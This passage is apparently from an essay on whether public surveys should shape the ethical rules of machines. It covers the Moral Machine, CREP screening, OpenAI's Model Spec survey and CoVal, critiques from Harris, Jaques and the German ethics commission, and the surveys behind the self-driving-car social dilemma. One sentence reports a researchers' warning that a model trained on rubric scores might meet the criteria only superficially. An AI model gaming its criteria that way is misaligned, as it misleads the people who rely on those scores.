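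In Rawls's method, a thinker may give up a principle that clashes with too many of their judgements. CREP leaves the theories unchanged and only tests how well a preference fits them, because it aims to find a policy that people with different theories can accept. A utilitarian and a Kantian who agree on little else can both support a rule that cars ignore the sex of the victims. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a preference and others reject it.

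One part of the screening is hard to defend. Savulescu and colleagues want to use what people do to correct what they say, and they give prenatal testing as an example. Surveys suggest that fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Such a survey asks for a prediction, and behaviour can show that the prediction was wrong. But the Moral Machine asked what a car should do. The father who thinks it right to press the button, but doubts that he could, has not misreported his moral judgement. An official who replaced that judgement with the father's behaviour would close the judgement-choice gap only by discarding the answer to the question the official had asked.

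### Lives, age and status

Savulescu and colleagues think that the Moral Machine's data pass the screening fairly well. Most visitors were young, educated men, but many thousands of other people took part, and no trait in the optional questionnaire reversed any of the nine preferences. Visitors who read descriptions of the dilemmas answered like those who saw pictures. Their judgment seems generous, because the questionnaire compares only people who chose to visit the site, and the choice between words and pictures is one of many features that might have influenced the answers. The site also gave visitors little reason to stop and reflect, and CREP requires reflection.

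If the data pass, the deliberators turn to the theories. Savulescu and colleagues use utilitarianism, Kantianism and contractualism. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualists, in a simplified version of Rawls's view, ask which rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of those affected they would be. Savulescu and colleagues apply these theories to numbers and age but only list the preference for high status, so the row on status below extends their method.

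| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Supports | Supports | Rejects | Survives |
| Young over old | Supports | Supports if the age gap is large | Rejects | Survives in part |
| High status over low | Depends on the consequences | Probably rejects | Rejects | Probably fails |

Suppose a car can spare either five people or one. A contractualist who does not know which of the six he will be has five chances in six of living if the car spares the five, one in six if it spares the one, and an even chance if it tosses a coin. He therefore agrees with the utilitarian that the car should spare the five. A strict Kantian would toss the coin, or would forbid the car to turn on someone who was not involved. Savulescu and colleagues set the Kantian position aside partly because it is so far from what the public thinks. In one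 study they cite, only two of 109 participants wanted a coin to decide between one life and five. Here the public's preference counts against a theory, although the procedure mostly uses theories to judge the public's preferences.

Utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead of them, and someone behind the veil of ignorance would probably agree when choosing between a child of ten and a woman of eighty. Between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old, the same person might prefer a coin toss. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that perhaps only large differences in age should count, but they leave the question open. The Moral Machine's results give only an average effect of age, so a designer could not use them to find the cut-off. The German commission's guidelines, which Savulescu and colleagues class as Kantian, would rule out favouring the child even over the woman of eighty.

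The theories do not immediately rule out a preference for sparing people of higher status. Savulescu and colleagues reject sex as a criterion because men's and women's lives have broadly equal future value, so nobody behind the veil would have a reason to prefer one sex. Executives, however, live longer on average than homeless people, and expected years of life were part of the reason for sparing the young. Someone behind the veil who cared only about his own prospects might therefore spare the executive. To exclude status, a contractualist needs a further reason, for example that the homeless man's shorter life expectancy is already an injustice and the car would add to it by sparing the executive. A utilitarian might point to the fear and anger of people who learn that cars spare the rich first. These are good reasons, and the preference probably fails. But to reject it, the deliberators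 would have to rely on a view about justice as well as check whether the preference coheres with the theories.

### What the public still contributes

Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias, which theories are reasonable and how they apply. Savulescu and colleagues leave the final decision to a fairly small group of policymakers, which they say is unavoidable when a question is technically complex and needs specialist knowledge. To the worry that this puts experts back in charge, they reply that the public speaks first, through surveys and where possible through juries, and that its answers constrain what policymakers can decide. They think officials should represent the public by looking for coherence between its intuitions and its often conflicting principles, and should set aside their own intuitions.

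This would prevent an official from doing just as he likes, but he still helps to choose the theories. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that moral philosophers take seriously over those that are merely popular, though they want some balance between the two. If the list is utilitarianism, contractualism and Kantianism, two theories support the preference for the young and one opposes it. Replacing contractualism with strict egalitarianism would leave one in favour and two against. Savulescu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which choices behind a veil of ignorance often closely resembled utilitarian ones. If contractualism and utilitarianism nearly always agree, counting them separately may count the same consideration twice.

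We can see whether the public contributes anything by imagining that it had answered differently. If visitors to the Moral Machine had preferred to spare men, the policy would still ignore sex, because all three theories do. If they had preferred to spare the old over the young, no preference about age would have had both popular and theoretical support, and cars would presumably have ignored age. If half of them had wanted to toss a coin between one life and five, the Kantian position would have been much harder to dismiss. So public answers matter mainly where reasonable theories disagree, which is where Savulescu and colleagues explicitly say they should. Theories disagree about most sacrificial dilemmas, so the public's role is substantial.

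Their suggestion for breaking deadlocks between theories is less convincing. They say deliberators can give more weight to the theories that better capture the public's views. But then a preference might prevail because it fits a theory that gained its weight by fitting that same preference.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

Savulescu and colleagues tried their procedure only on paper. In August 2025 the AI company OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise with a real document to amend, the Model Spec, which is its public description of how its language models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and twenty chatbot requests, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree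 about the best reply. For each request, participants ranked four replies and explained their ranking in writing. They also scored a ready-made list of criteria for a good reply, known as a rubric, and could add criteria of their own.

The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies in the order the Spec seemed to require. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so its rankings may sometimes have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

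OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, some by hand and some with an automated system, and sent them to internal review. The reviewers weighed them against the company's safety policy, changes it was already making, and risks that nobody could see in the survey data. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the exercise, gives an example of each outcome:

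- OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.
- It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported this and the company already intended something of the kind, but it wanted to work out safeguards first.
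- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants also favoured, because of the risk that someone would target individuals on a large scale.

The refusal is the clearest case of screening. A participant who ranks four replies to one user sees one person asking for a persuasive leaflet, and may not think of a campaign that sends a different leaflet to each of a million people. OpenAI's reviewers corrected for this much as CREP would. But they tested the answers against safety policy and practical constraints, whereas CREP tests them against rival ethical theories, and they worked for a company that sells the product. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to instructions that have more authority, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

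### The reasons behind the rankings

The deliberators in CREP have to judge whether people's reasons for preferring a reply are good, and a ranking does not reveal those reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria from OpenAI's survey, about 15,000 for 986 requests. Participants had rated each criterion from −10, for something the reply should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. The full dataset includes conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

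One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone, although the two can conflict. The short version of the list includes neither criterion. It says a response should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype and mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and should not encourage job advertisements for men only. Leaving out the conflict makes the list easier to apply, but it also means that the list, like the principles Huang and colleagues collected, is of little help in a sacrificial dilemma.

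To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the combined order for about 75 per cent of the pairs. The criteria therefore predict a group's average preference better than its individual members' choices.

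Hitzig and colleagues warn that a high score means a reply agrees with these particular participants, who had opted in, not that the reply is good. The ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote. Language models did part of the cleaning and merging, so their quirks may have affected which criteria remained. The short version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. Hitzig and colleagues see the dataset mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, partly because a model trained to maximise the score might give replies that meet the criteria only superficially.

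### Judging as an onlooker

Respondents to a trolley question at least know who will die. In OpenAI's survey, a hypothetical user made the requests, and participants judged the replies as onlookers. They did not have to rank the replies to the manager from the point of view of a woman who had applied for the job. They also compared individual replies rather than rules, and OpenAI worked out the amendments afterwards. The company concedes that participants considered each kind of behaviour in isolation. They could support erotica, for instance, without considering the safety of children.

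The survey therefore could not have revealed even a large self-other gap. CREP partly makes up for this through contractualism, which requires deliberators to imagine being each person affected, although they are still imagining on other people's behalf. OpenAI describes no such test in its internal review. If it ran the same survey about which ward should get the last ventilators, people would rank four replies to the hospital manager, and nobody would answer as a patient on the ward that went without.

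### Who writes the document

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI says that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already led to some changes, though it did not think the studies reflected broad perspectives yet. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI regularly revises the Spec in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

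The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's own account that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is also a company document, unlike the experimental one that Huang and colleagues compiled from the public's statements. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

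The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains an instruction that comes close to a rule for sacrificial dilemmas. If two instructions with the highest authority conflict, the model "should default to inaction". These instructions are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. The closest preference in the Moral Machine, for letting the car stay on course, was the weakest of the nine. Hitzig and colleagues list the twelve principles behind the requests in OpenAI's survey, and the instruction about inaction is not among them.

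## The case against deriving the rule from surveys

Even after screening, the preferences that remain can help decide whom a machine kills. Some critics think no survey answer should have this influence, for different reasons. Some appeal to consent, others to what happens when one answer becomes a rule for millions of cars, and others to constitutional rights. Thomson's later work suggests a further argument, based on what people would refuse to do themselves. Someone can accept any of these arguments without the others, and they exclude different rules.

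### Approval and consent

The British philosopher John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the makers of the Moral Machine. They find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash. They then claim that these preferences are popular and tell buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions. They presume that agreement of this kind gives a moral licence. Finally, they treat the licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those deaths would save the occupants. Harris rejects all four steps, but the presumption about a moral licence matters most. His case against it comes to this:

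1. A program that will kill someone who has not agreed to die needs a justification that holds against that person.
2. The fact that other people would prefer him to die is not such a justification.
3. A survey reports only what other people prefer.

So a survey cannot justify the program. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) quotes Harris, who compares the attempt to settling whether the world is flat by finding out what people would like the answer to be.

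Harris objects here to the source of the permission to sacrifice people, not to sacrifice in general. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975) he imagined a society that kills people chosen by lot so that their organs can save several others, and he found the usual objections surprisingly weak. He cites two English cases to show how carefully the law treats such permission. In 1884 two shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they had acted to save three lives. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although this would kill the weaker one. It did so only after long argument and said that its decision set no precedent.

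Paulo and colleagues reply that law changes, and that in a constitutional democracy almost any majority preference may become law if it respects fundamental rights. This seems right, and it weakens the second premise. Most of us think a parliament may, within limits, raise the speed limit knowing that more people will die, without asking each of them to agree. Paulo and colleagues also point out that the sailors and the surgeons dealt with one emergency, whereas a regulator makes a general rule before anyone is in danger. But they concede to Harris that if 70 per cent of a population are elderly and vote that cars should spare the elderly, the size of the majority counts for little, because the voters have chosen themselves over a minority.

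Harris shows, as LaCroix also argued, that public approval alone does not make a sacrifice permissible. His argument does not rule out a legislature consulting a survey, because a legislature's authority comes from elections and from the limits on its power. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, cite the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the website's data as evidence that some people do make the inference Harris attacks, although Awad and colleagues say they do not want a referendum. That system uses survey answers to decide whom to hit, without a legislature reviewing the decision.

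Such a system also depends on the quality of the answers. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) object to basing policy on the experiment in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a letter to Nature. Furey and Hill describe what happened when one of them asked some relatives to take part. A few thought a character carrying a medical symbol was a doctor, while others thought it was a patient, and they chose differently as a result. A clearer picture would fix that problem, but it would not answer Harris's objection, which applies equally to a perfect survey.

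### From one crash to a million

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects to the question rather than to the people who answer it. She writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A rule's effects on people depend on the combined results of all the crashes it governs and on how everyone changes their behaviour in response to it. A respondent who looks at one crash sees neither. A designer needs to know what sort of world the rule would create, and Jaques concludes that such answers have no bearing on that.

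Jaques's main example is the preference for sparing children over the elderly. Many people find it natural to spare the baby in the stroller in a single crash. Jaques asks us to imagine a supermarket car park where every car follows that rule. Children can run around without fear, while the cars swerve around them and into old people. Old people can then no longer shop safely, an outcome nobody voted for when they chose to spare the baby.

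A rule can also turn a weak preference into an absolute one. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women slightly more often than men, in about 56 of every 100 decisions. If a designer programs a car to follow the majority, it will spare the woman and kill the man in every crash where it must choose between them, and the other 44 per cent of answers will have no effect.

People's reactions to a rule create further problems. If cars always avoid pedestrians in the road, even by mounting the pavement, it becomes safer to walk in the road. If they spare only pedestrians who cross legally, the rule in effect punishes jaywalking with death. Furey and Hill imagine a car that must hit one of two others, whose drivers differ only in that one is wearing a seat belt. To save the most lives, it should hit the driver with the belt, who is more likely to survive, but then the careful driver is hit because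 the other was reckless.

The car park example is exaggerated. A car moving at walking pace can nearly always stop, and if unavoidable choices are rare, the rule adds very little to an old person's risk. Kidney exchanges support Jaques's argument better, because the program constantly has to choose between patients. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, weights used only to break ties still produced a large gap between favoured and unfavoured patients. The people whose answers set the weights had compared two patients at a time and had not chosen that gap.

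A supporter of surveys can reply that researchers should ask about policies instead. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, and a survey could show people two sets of casualty figures, such as the ones Awad and colleagues imagined for passengers and cyclists. Jaques does not seem opposed to this, since she ends by wondering whether someone could make a game about the structural questions that is as much fun as the Moral Machine. Her argument therefore counts against deriving a rule from answers about single crashes, which make up most of the existing data, but not against asking people whether they would accept a rule once they have seen its effects.

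Even with better questions, a respondent who must pick a victim cannot answer, as Jaques does, that the town should put up guard rails, improve the view at crossings or move the crossing to where people want to cross. A council can do all of these things. For the crashes that remain, Jaques suggests that a rule with an element of chance may be fairer than one that sets winners and losers in advance.

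### Rules that no majority may adopt

Some preferences remain objectionable even if people have seen all their effects. Germany's constitution already bars majorities from overriding certain rules, and the government's ethics commission drew on it in its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*. The ninth of the report's twenty rules deals most directly with whom a car may hit. When an accident is unavoidable, it strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which would mean accepting one person's death in order to save others. It then says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

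According to the commission, a car can reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another if the decision is made before a crash. At that point nobody knows who will be hit, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand.

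Awad and colleagues' two imaginary programs, compared with conventional cars, show how much the words "in equal measure" matter.

| Program | Passenger deaths | Fall | Cyclist deaths | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 to 15 | 81% | 20 to 5 | 75% |
| Second | 80 to 1 | 99% | 20 to 19 | 5% |

The first program comes close to meeting the commission's condition, and the second clearly fails it, although both save 80 lives. Surveying people only about the total would not reveal this difference.

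After setting out this argument, the commission still denied that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it called any killing by an autonomous vehicle a wrong. It relied on a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the Aviation Security Act on the ground that sacrificing innocent people for others turns them into mere instruments. But where several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought it reasonable to require the action that would kill the fewest people. Its members could not agree on this point and asked for further study.

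The ninth rule also forbids those who help to create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. In the case of the father and the ten pedestrians, this suggests that the car should turn into the wall. Yet the commission says elsewhere that nobody may oblige the user of a car to give up his own life for others, and it does not explain how a programmer should follow both instructions.

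Parliament later put part of this into law. According to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), the Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human supervisor can intervene. The act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If lives are in danger whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal features. The act does not specify whether five lives count for more than one, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Kirchmair also notes that the European Union adopted its own regulation in August 2022. So in 2026 a manufacturer in Germany may not program a car to prefer the young, however popular that would be, but there is no legal rule on whether the car should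 save the greater number.

Critics of the Moral Machine make a similar case from human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of that right. It permits lethal force for only a few purposes, such as defending someone against unlawful violence. Suppose a car must hit either an old man or a young one. If it ignores their ages, each has some chance of surviving, but if it always hits the older person, the old man loses that chance because of a trait the law is supposed to disregard. A program that followed public opinion might take that chance away from old people in one country and from children in another.

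Paulo and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that a preference is immoral because it breaks a law. That reasoning is circular, since someone who holds the preference can say that the law should change. They add that states have a duty under the Convention to protect people from avoidable dangers, which might even require a rule for choosing whom to save. Age also raises a difficulty that sex does not. Nearly everyone is young first and old later, so a rule that favours the young could treat everybody alike over a whole life. But this argument offers little to people who are already 80 when the cars are introduced, because the rule disadvantages them and they never benefited from it when they were young.

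The argument from rights is therefore strong against rules about sex, status and fitness, and somewhat weaker against a rule about age. It works much like Savulescu and colleagues' screening, except that a court applies it and public support cannot outweigh it. It helps much less with choices that involve no personal features, since the Convention does not specify whether the car should stay on course or swerve.

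### Making someone else pay

Thomson's argument in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) concerns the person who decides, and it would apply even if everyone in the case were exactly alike. She gives the passer-by at the switch a third option. Besides letting the trolley kill five people or turning it onto the one workman, he can turn it onto himself.

1. If the passer-by can turn the trolley on himself, he may not turn it on the workman instead.
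2. He need not turn it on himself, because morality does not demand that people give up their lives for strangers.
3. He may therefore do nothing, and let the five die.
4. In the ordinary switch case he cannot turn the trolley on himself. But if he would have refused to do so, he cannot decently make the workman pay for his good deed.
5. If he would have agreed, the workman has still not consented, and has no more duty to be a hero than the passer-by had.

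Either way, he may not turn the trolley. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem* (2012) quotes the comparison Thomson uses to support the first step. A man wants to send money to the charity Oxfam. He could send his own but doesn't feel like it, so he steals someone else's. Thomson says that turning the trolley on the workman is much worse than this theft, because it kills him.

If this argument is sound, it raises a new objection to using surveys. Respondents who choose to kill one person and save five usually give up nothing, and researchers seldom ask them whether they would die for the five themselves. Thomson thought very few of us could decently claim the right to turn the trolley. If a million people each lack that right, it is not obvious that adding up their votes would create it.

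Shaver's reply about the president who dodged the draft already gave reason to doubt that we can infer what a person may do from his character. Shaver makes the point more sharply with a trivial injury. Suppose a man would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. He can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's to save them, but he should still do it, because otherwise five people die.

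Kamm (2024) objects to a different part of the argument. Thomson treats imposing a loss on someone as the same as demanding that he volunteer for it, and Kamm thinks these are different. A government may draft people who would not volunteer and have no duty to. A witness may give evidence that convicts another man, though he need not testify against himself. Someone may shield the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off the shield and kill one other person, even if he would not do so if he were the one who would die. In each case, a person has to accept that others may impose the same loss on him, but he does not have to volunteer for it.

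The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a theory that explains the difference. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he sets out an agent-centred prerogative, which lets a person give his own interests more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view, up to a limit. Suppose, with an invented number, that the passer-by may count his own life ten times. He may then refuse to die to save five people, but not to save a hundred. The factor of ten applies only to his own life, so his refusal to die gives him no reason to count the workman's life as more than one against the five.

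This does not prove that the passer-by may turn the trolley. The workman may have a right that forbids it, as Thomson came to believe. But Shaver observes that if the passer-by's own sacrifice is optional because of a prerogative of this kind, the prerogative does not explain why he may not impose a sacrifice on the workman. The workman may also give his own life ten times the weight, and Kamm would allow him to send the trolley back if he could.

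Neither a car nor its maker can claim this prerogative by refusing to sacrifice its own life. On any ordinary view a car has no life to protect, and the engineer who programs it is not at risk in the crash. The program also determines what happens to pedestrians, who have the same prerogative as the passenger, so the maker cannot justify favoring the passenger by claiming to act for him as a bodyguard would. If every life counts ten times for its owner, the father's case changes from 1 against 10 to 10 against 100, which is the same ratio. The prerogative therefore gives a regulator who has to be fair to both sides no reason to favor either.

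The passenger has a better claim, because his own life is at stake. The Ethics Commission describes a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. In an ordinary car he makes that choice himself, but in an automated car the programmer has already made it for him. The commission worries that someone else has then decided whether he should die, even if the decision is right. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by letting buyers choose in advance whether their car may sacrifice them. That would let a person volunteer, but it would not give him a right to buy a car that runs over ten people to save him, because even if he may refuse to die to rescue others, it isn't clear that he may kill them.

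Thomson exempts drivers, who would kill the five rather than let them die, and holds that a driver must turn the trolley, even onto himself if he can, according to Kamm. Kamm objects that Thomson's principle, that one must not kill five if one can kill one instead, would also permit the driver to push a fat man off a bridge to stop his own trolley. But on Thomson's view a self-driving car is surely more like the driver than the passer-by, because the car itself will hit somebody. If so, her argument would mean that the father, as a remote operator with a button, must not press it, but would not forbid the manufacturer to build a utilitarian car.

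Thomson's objection works no better when applied to kidneys. Kamm imagines someone with a spare life preserver who can throw it either to one drowning person or to five. He may throw it to the five even though he would not give up a preserver he needed himself. If being unwilling to die disqualified him, members of a transplant committee could not choose between patients unless they were ready to die for them. Thomson's seems the weakest of the objections to surveys. It still supports requiring people who back a rule to accept that it may be applied to them, but not requiring them to volunteer.

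### Who decides instead?

The critics mostly explain why survey respondents should not choose the rule, and say less about who should. If nobody else chooses it, manufacturers will. They know what their cars can do, but they also profit from selling them, and people outside the cars have given them no mandate. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the German commission, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

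The commission was the obvious alternative to surveys. The transport minister appointed its fourteen members, including a director of Daimler, the head of research at Volkswagen, the president of the motorists' club, the chairman of the consumer organisations and a Catholic bishop. No association of pedestrians or cyclists had a seat. The members had expertise in law and engineering, but they disagreed on whether a car may kill one person to save several, and it is hard to see what further expertise would have settled the question. Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed.

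Courts can strike down a rule that violates someone's rights, but they cannot choose among the rules that remain. That choice is left to legislatures, and three of the four arguments against surveys support leaving it there. Passengers and pedestrians both elect a parliament, so it can impose risks that no survey could authorize. It can consider a rule's effects over a million journeys, and it has to respect the constitution. It also has good reason to find out what voters think. Paulo and Kirchmair, in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, conclude that "we the people" have to decide whom to save, whether we like it or not.

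A critic can accept this and still refuse to let a survey set the rule, because legislators have to defend their choice in public and can lose their seats over it, while nobody can hold a website's visitors to account for their clicks. But a parliament's authority helps little if it leaves the question open. The German parliament had the commission's report, which asked for further study, and did not settle whether the number of people at risk should count. A company that builds driverless cars for German roads still has to program them to do something when one person is in one lane and five are in the other.

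## Do people want one rule for others and another for themselves?

The best-known evidence suggests that most people would approve of a self-driving car that saves the greater number and hope that others bought it, but would want a different one for themselves and oppose a law requiring it. This evidence comes from six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in the United States between June and November 2015. They concluded that self-driving cars create a social dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking a rule that would leave everyone better off if all followed it. This explains why people would not buy the car they approve of, but it explains their opposition to the law much less well.

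### The six surveys

The respondents came from Mechanical Turk and earned 25 cents each. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy final question about the scenario, typically about a tenth of the sample.

| Study | Respondents | What they considered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger against ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger |
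| 2 | 451 | One passenger against 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when the sacrifice saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Riding in the car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member | With a family member aboard, median likelihood of buying was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the utilitarian car |
| 4 | 267 | 100 points to divide among programs, once each for morality, other people's cars and one's own | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for others' cars and 33 for one's own |
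| 5 | 376 | A human driver or a program that could sacrifice the car's occupant to save 1 or 10 pedestrians | Median morality was 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | A law requiring cars to minimise deaths, when riding alone, with a relative or with one's child | Median likelihood of buying was 59 without the law and 21 with it |

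In Study 3, people still rated the sacrifice as moral when they imagined a relative dying with them, with an average rating probably between 54 and 66 out of 100. So the same people approved of a program they did not want in their own cars. Study 4 shows that they objected specifically to sacrificing the passenger. A program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures, and people were willing to buy a car that used it.

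The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured it. In Study 3, the utilitarian car's score was less than half the protective car's, but in Study 4 people still gave the self-sacrificing program a third of the points for their own cars. Even the protective car had a median score of only 50 in Study 3, so some of the reluctance was probably about self-driving cars in general.

People opposed the law less strongly than the purchase figures might lead readers to expect. In Study 5, average support for the most popular version, in which a program saved ten people, was between 33 and 46 out of 100. In Study 6, support for regulation was highest when people imagined riding alone, but still averaged between 36 and 48.

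### The same questions in other countries

Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, found the gap again with a different design. Gill asked 1,006 Americans whether a car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or give neither priority. Some were asked about cars in general and others about a car they would buy or rent, so nobody had to reconcile two answers. The second group chose to protect passengers more often. Gill also tried three ways of closing the gap, none of which worked. Some respondents read that most people had chosen pedestrians or no priority, some had "no priority" as a default they could change, and some learned that their choice would be publicly visible.

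About a quarter of Gill's respondents were keen to buy a self-driving car. They favoured protecting passengers in everyone's cars, so they wanted the same rule for themselves as for others. They are the most likely first customers, and nothing suggests that they feel torn between principle and self-interest.

The gap appears in Japan too. *Causes of Social Dilemma*, which compares Japanese and American respondents, reports that Japanese people who usually rode with their families would not buy the car that minimises deaths. Their willingness to buy the car that protects its passengers did not depend on who rode with them.

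Other studies seem to contradict these. Mayer and colleagues asked Germans how the car should act. In a sample of 365 people from an online panel, most of those who answered as the passenger wanted the car to sacrifice them if that would save two or more pedestrians. They were still less willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who answered as pedestrians or observers, even when it would save ten people. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, most observers chose to sacrifice the passenger, but only 23 per cent of the Americans in Study 2 approved of doing so. Perhaps the Germans thought, like their government's commission, that people outside the car should not die to save those who bring the danger onto the road.

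Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, report a similar result from an Italian laboratory, where 185 people imagined riding in a car that could kill either them or three people crossing the road. Some had seven seconds to answer and others had to wait a minute. Across three dilemmas, between 52 and 68 per cent of each group chose their own death, with no clear difference between the groups. If people were selfish by instinct and generous only after thinking about how they would look, those in a hurry should have saved themselves more often. If anything, they did so less often, though the sample was too small to settle the point. In China, Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found that onlookers generally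 preferred the utilitarian decision even when it killed the driver.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Krügel and Uhl let 1,807 Germans move a self-driving car left or right, in 99 steps, between two other vehicles. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position was safest for the car, and moving towards either vehicle made a crash with it more likely. People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about 2.2 steps for each extra passenger if the self-driving car was empty and 1.6 if they imagined riding in it. The difference between these figures was not statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise enough to hide a fairly large one. In a follow-up, 92 per cent of 108 participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so most people in the main study had probably accepted the extra risk knowingly.

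Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be less severe when people face a risk instead of certain death, just as someone may enter a burning building to save a child if he has a chance of getting out. This is plausible, and it applies to car buyers. Someone who buys a utilitarian car accepts a tiny chance of dying for others, but Bonnefon and colleagues described a crash in which the buyer does die.

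However, Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, and Mayer and colleagues asked how it should act. Neither asked which car people would buy. The respondents in Study 3 also approved of the sacrifice while imagining themselves in the car. The German results therefore confirm that people still approve when they picture themselves as the victim, but they don't show whether Germans would buy the utilitarian car.

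### The arithmetic of the dilemma

Suppose everyone owns one car, rides in it alone, and spends the same amount of time on foot. Each year, each car has a probability e of a crash in which either its passenger or ten pedestrians must die. If there are N people, about Ne of these crashes happen every year. If all cars are utilitarian, each crash kills one passenger, so about Ne people die and each person's risk is e. If all cars are protective, each crash kills ten pedestrians, so about 10Ne people die and each person's risk is 10e.

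A car buyer's own car can kill him only when he is riding in it, while other people's cars can kill him only when he is on foot.

| His car | All other cars are utilitarian | All other cars are protective |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | e | 11e |
| Protective | 0 | 10e |

A buyer who chooses the protective car lowers his own risk by e (say, one in a million), whatever other buyers choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 10e (ten in a million) when it could have been e.

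This fits most of the results and explains why people would want others to have the utilitarian car but buy the protective one themselves. It may also explain why so few approved of sacrificing a passenger for a single pedestrian, since the risk in that case is e under either rule and nobody gains from everyone accepting that sacrifice.

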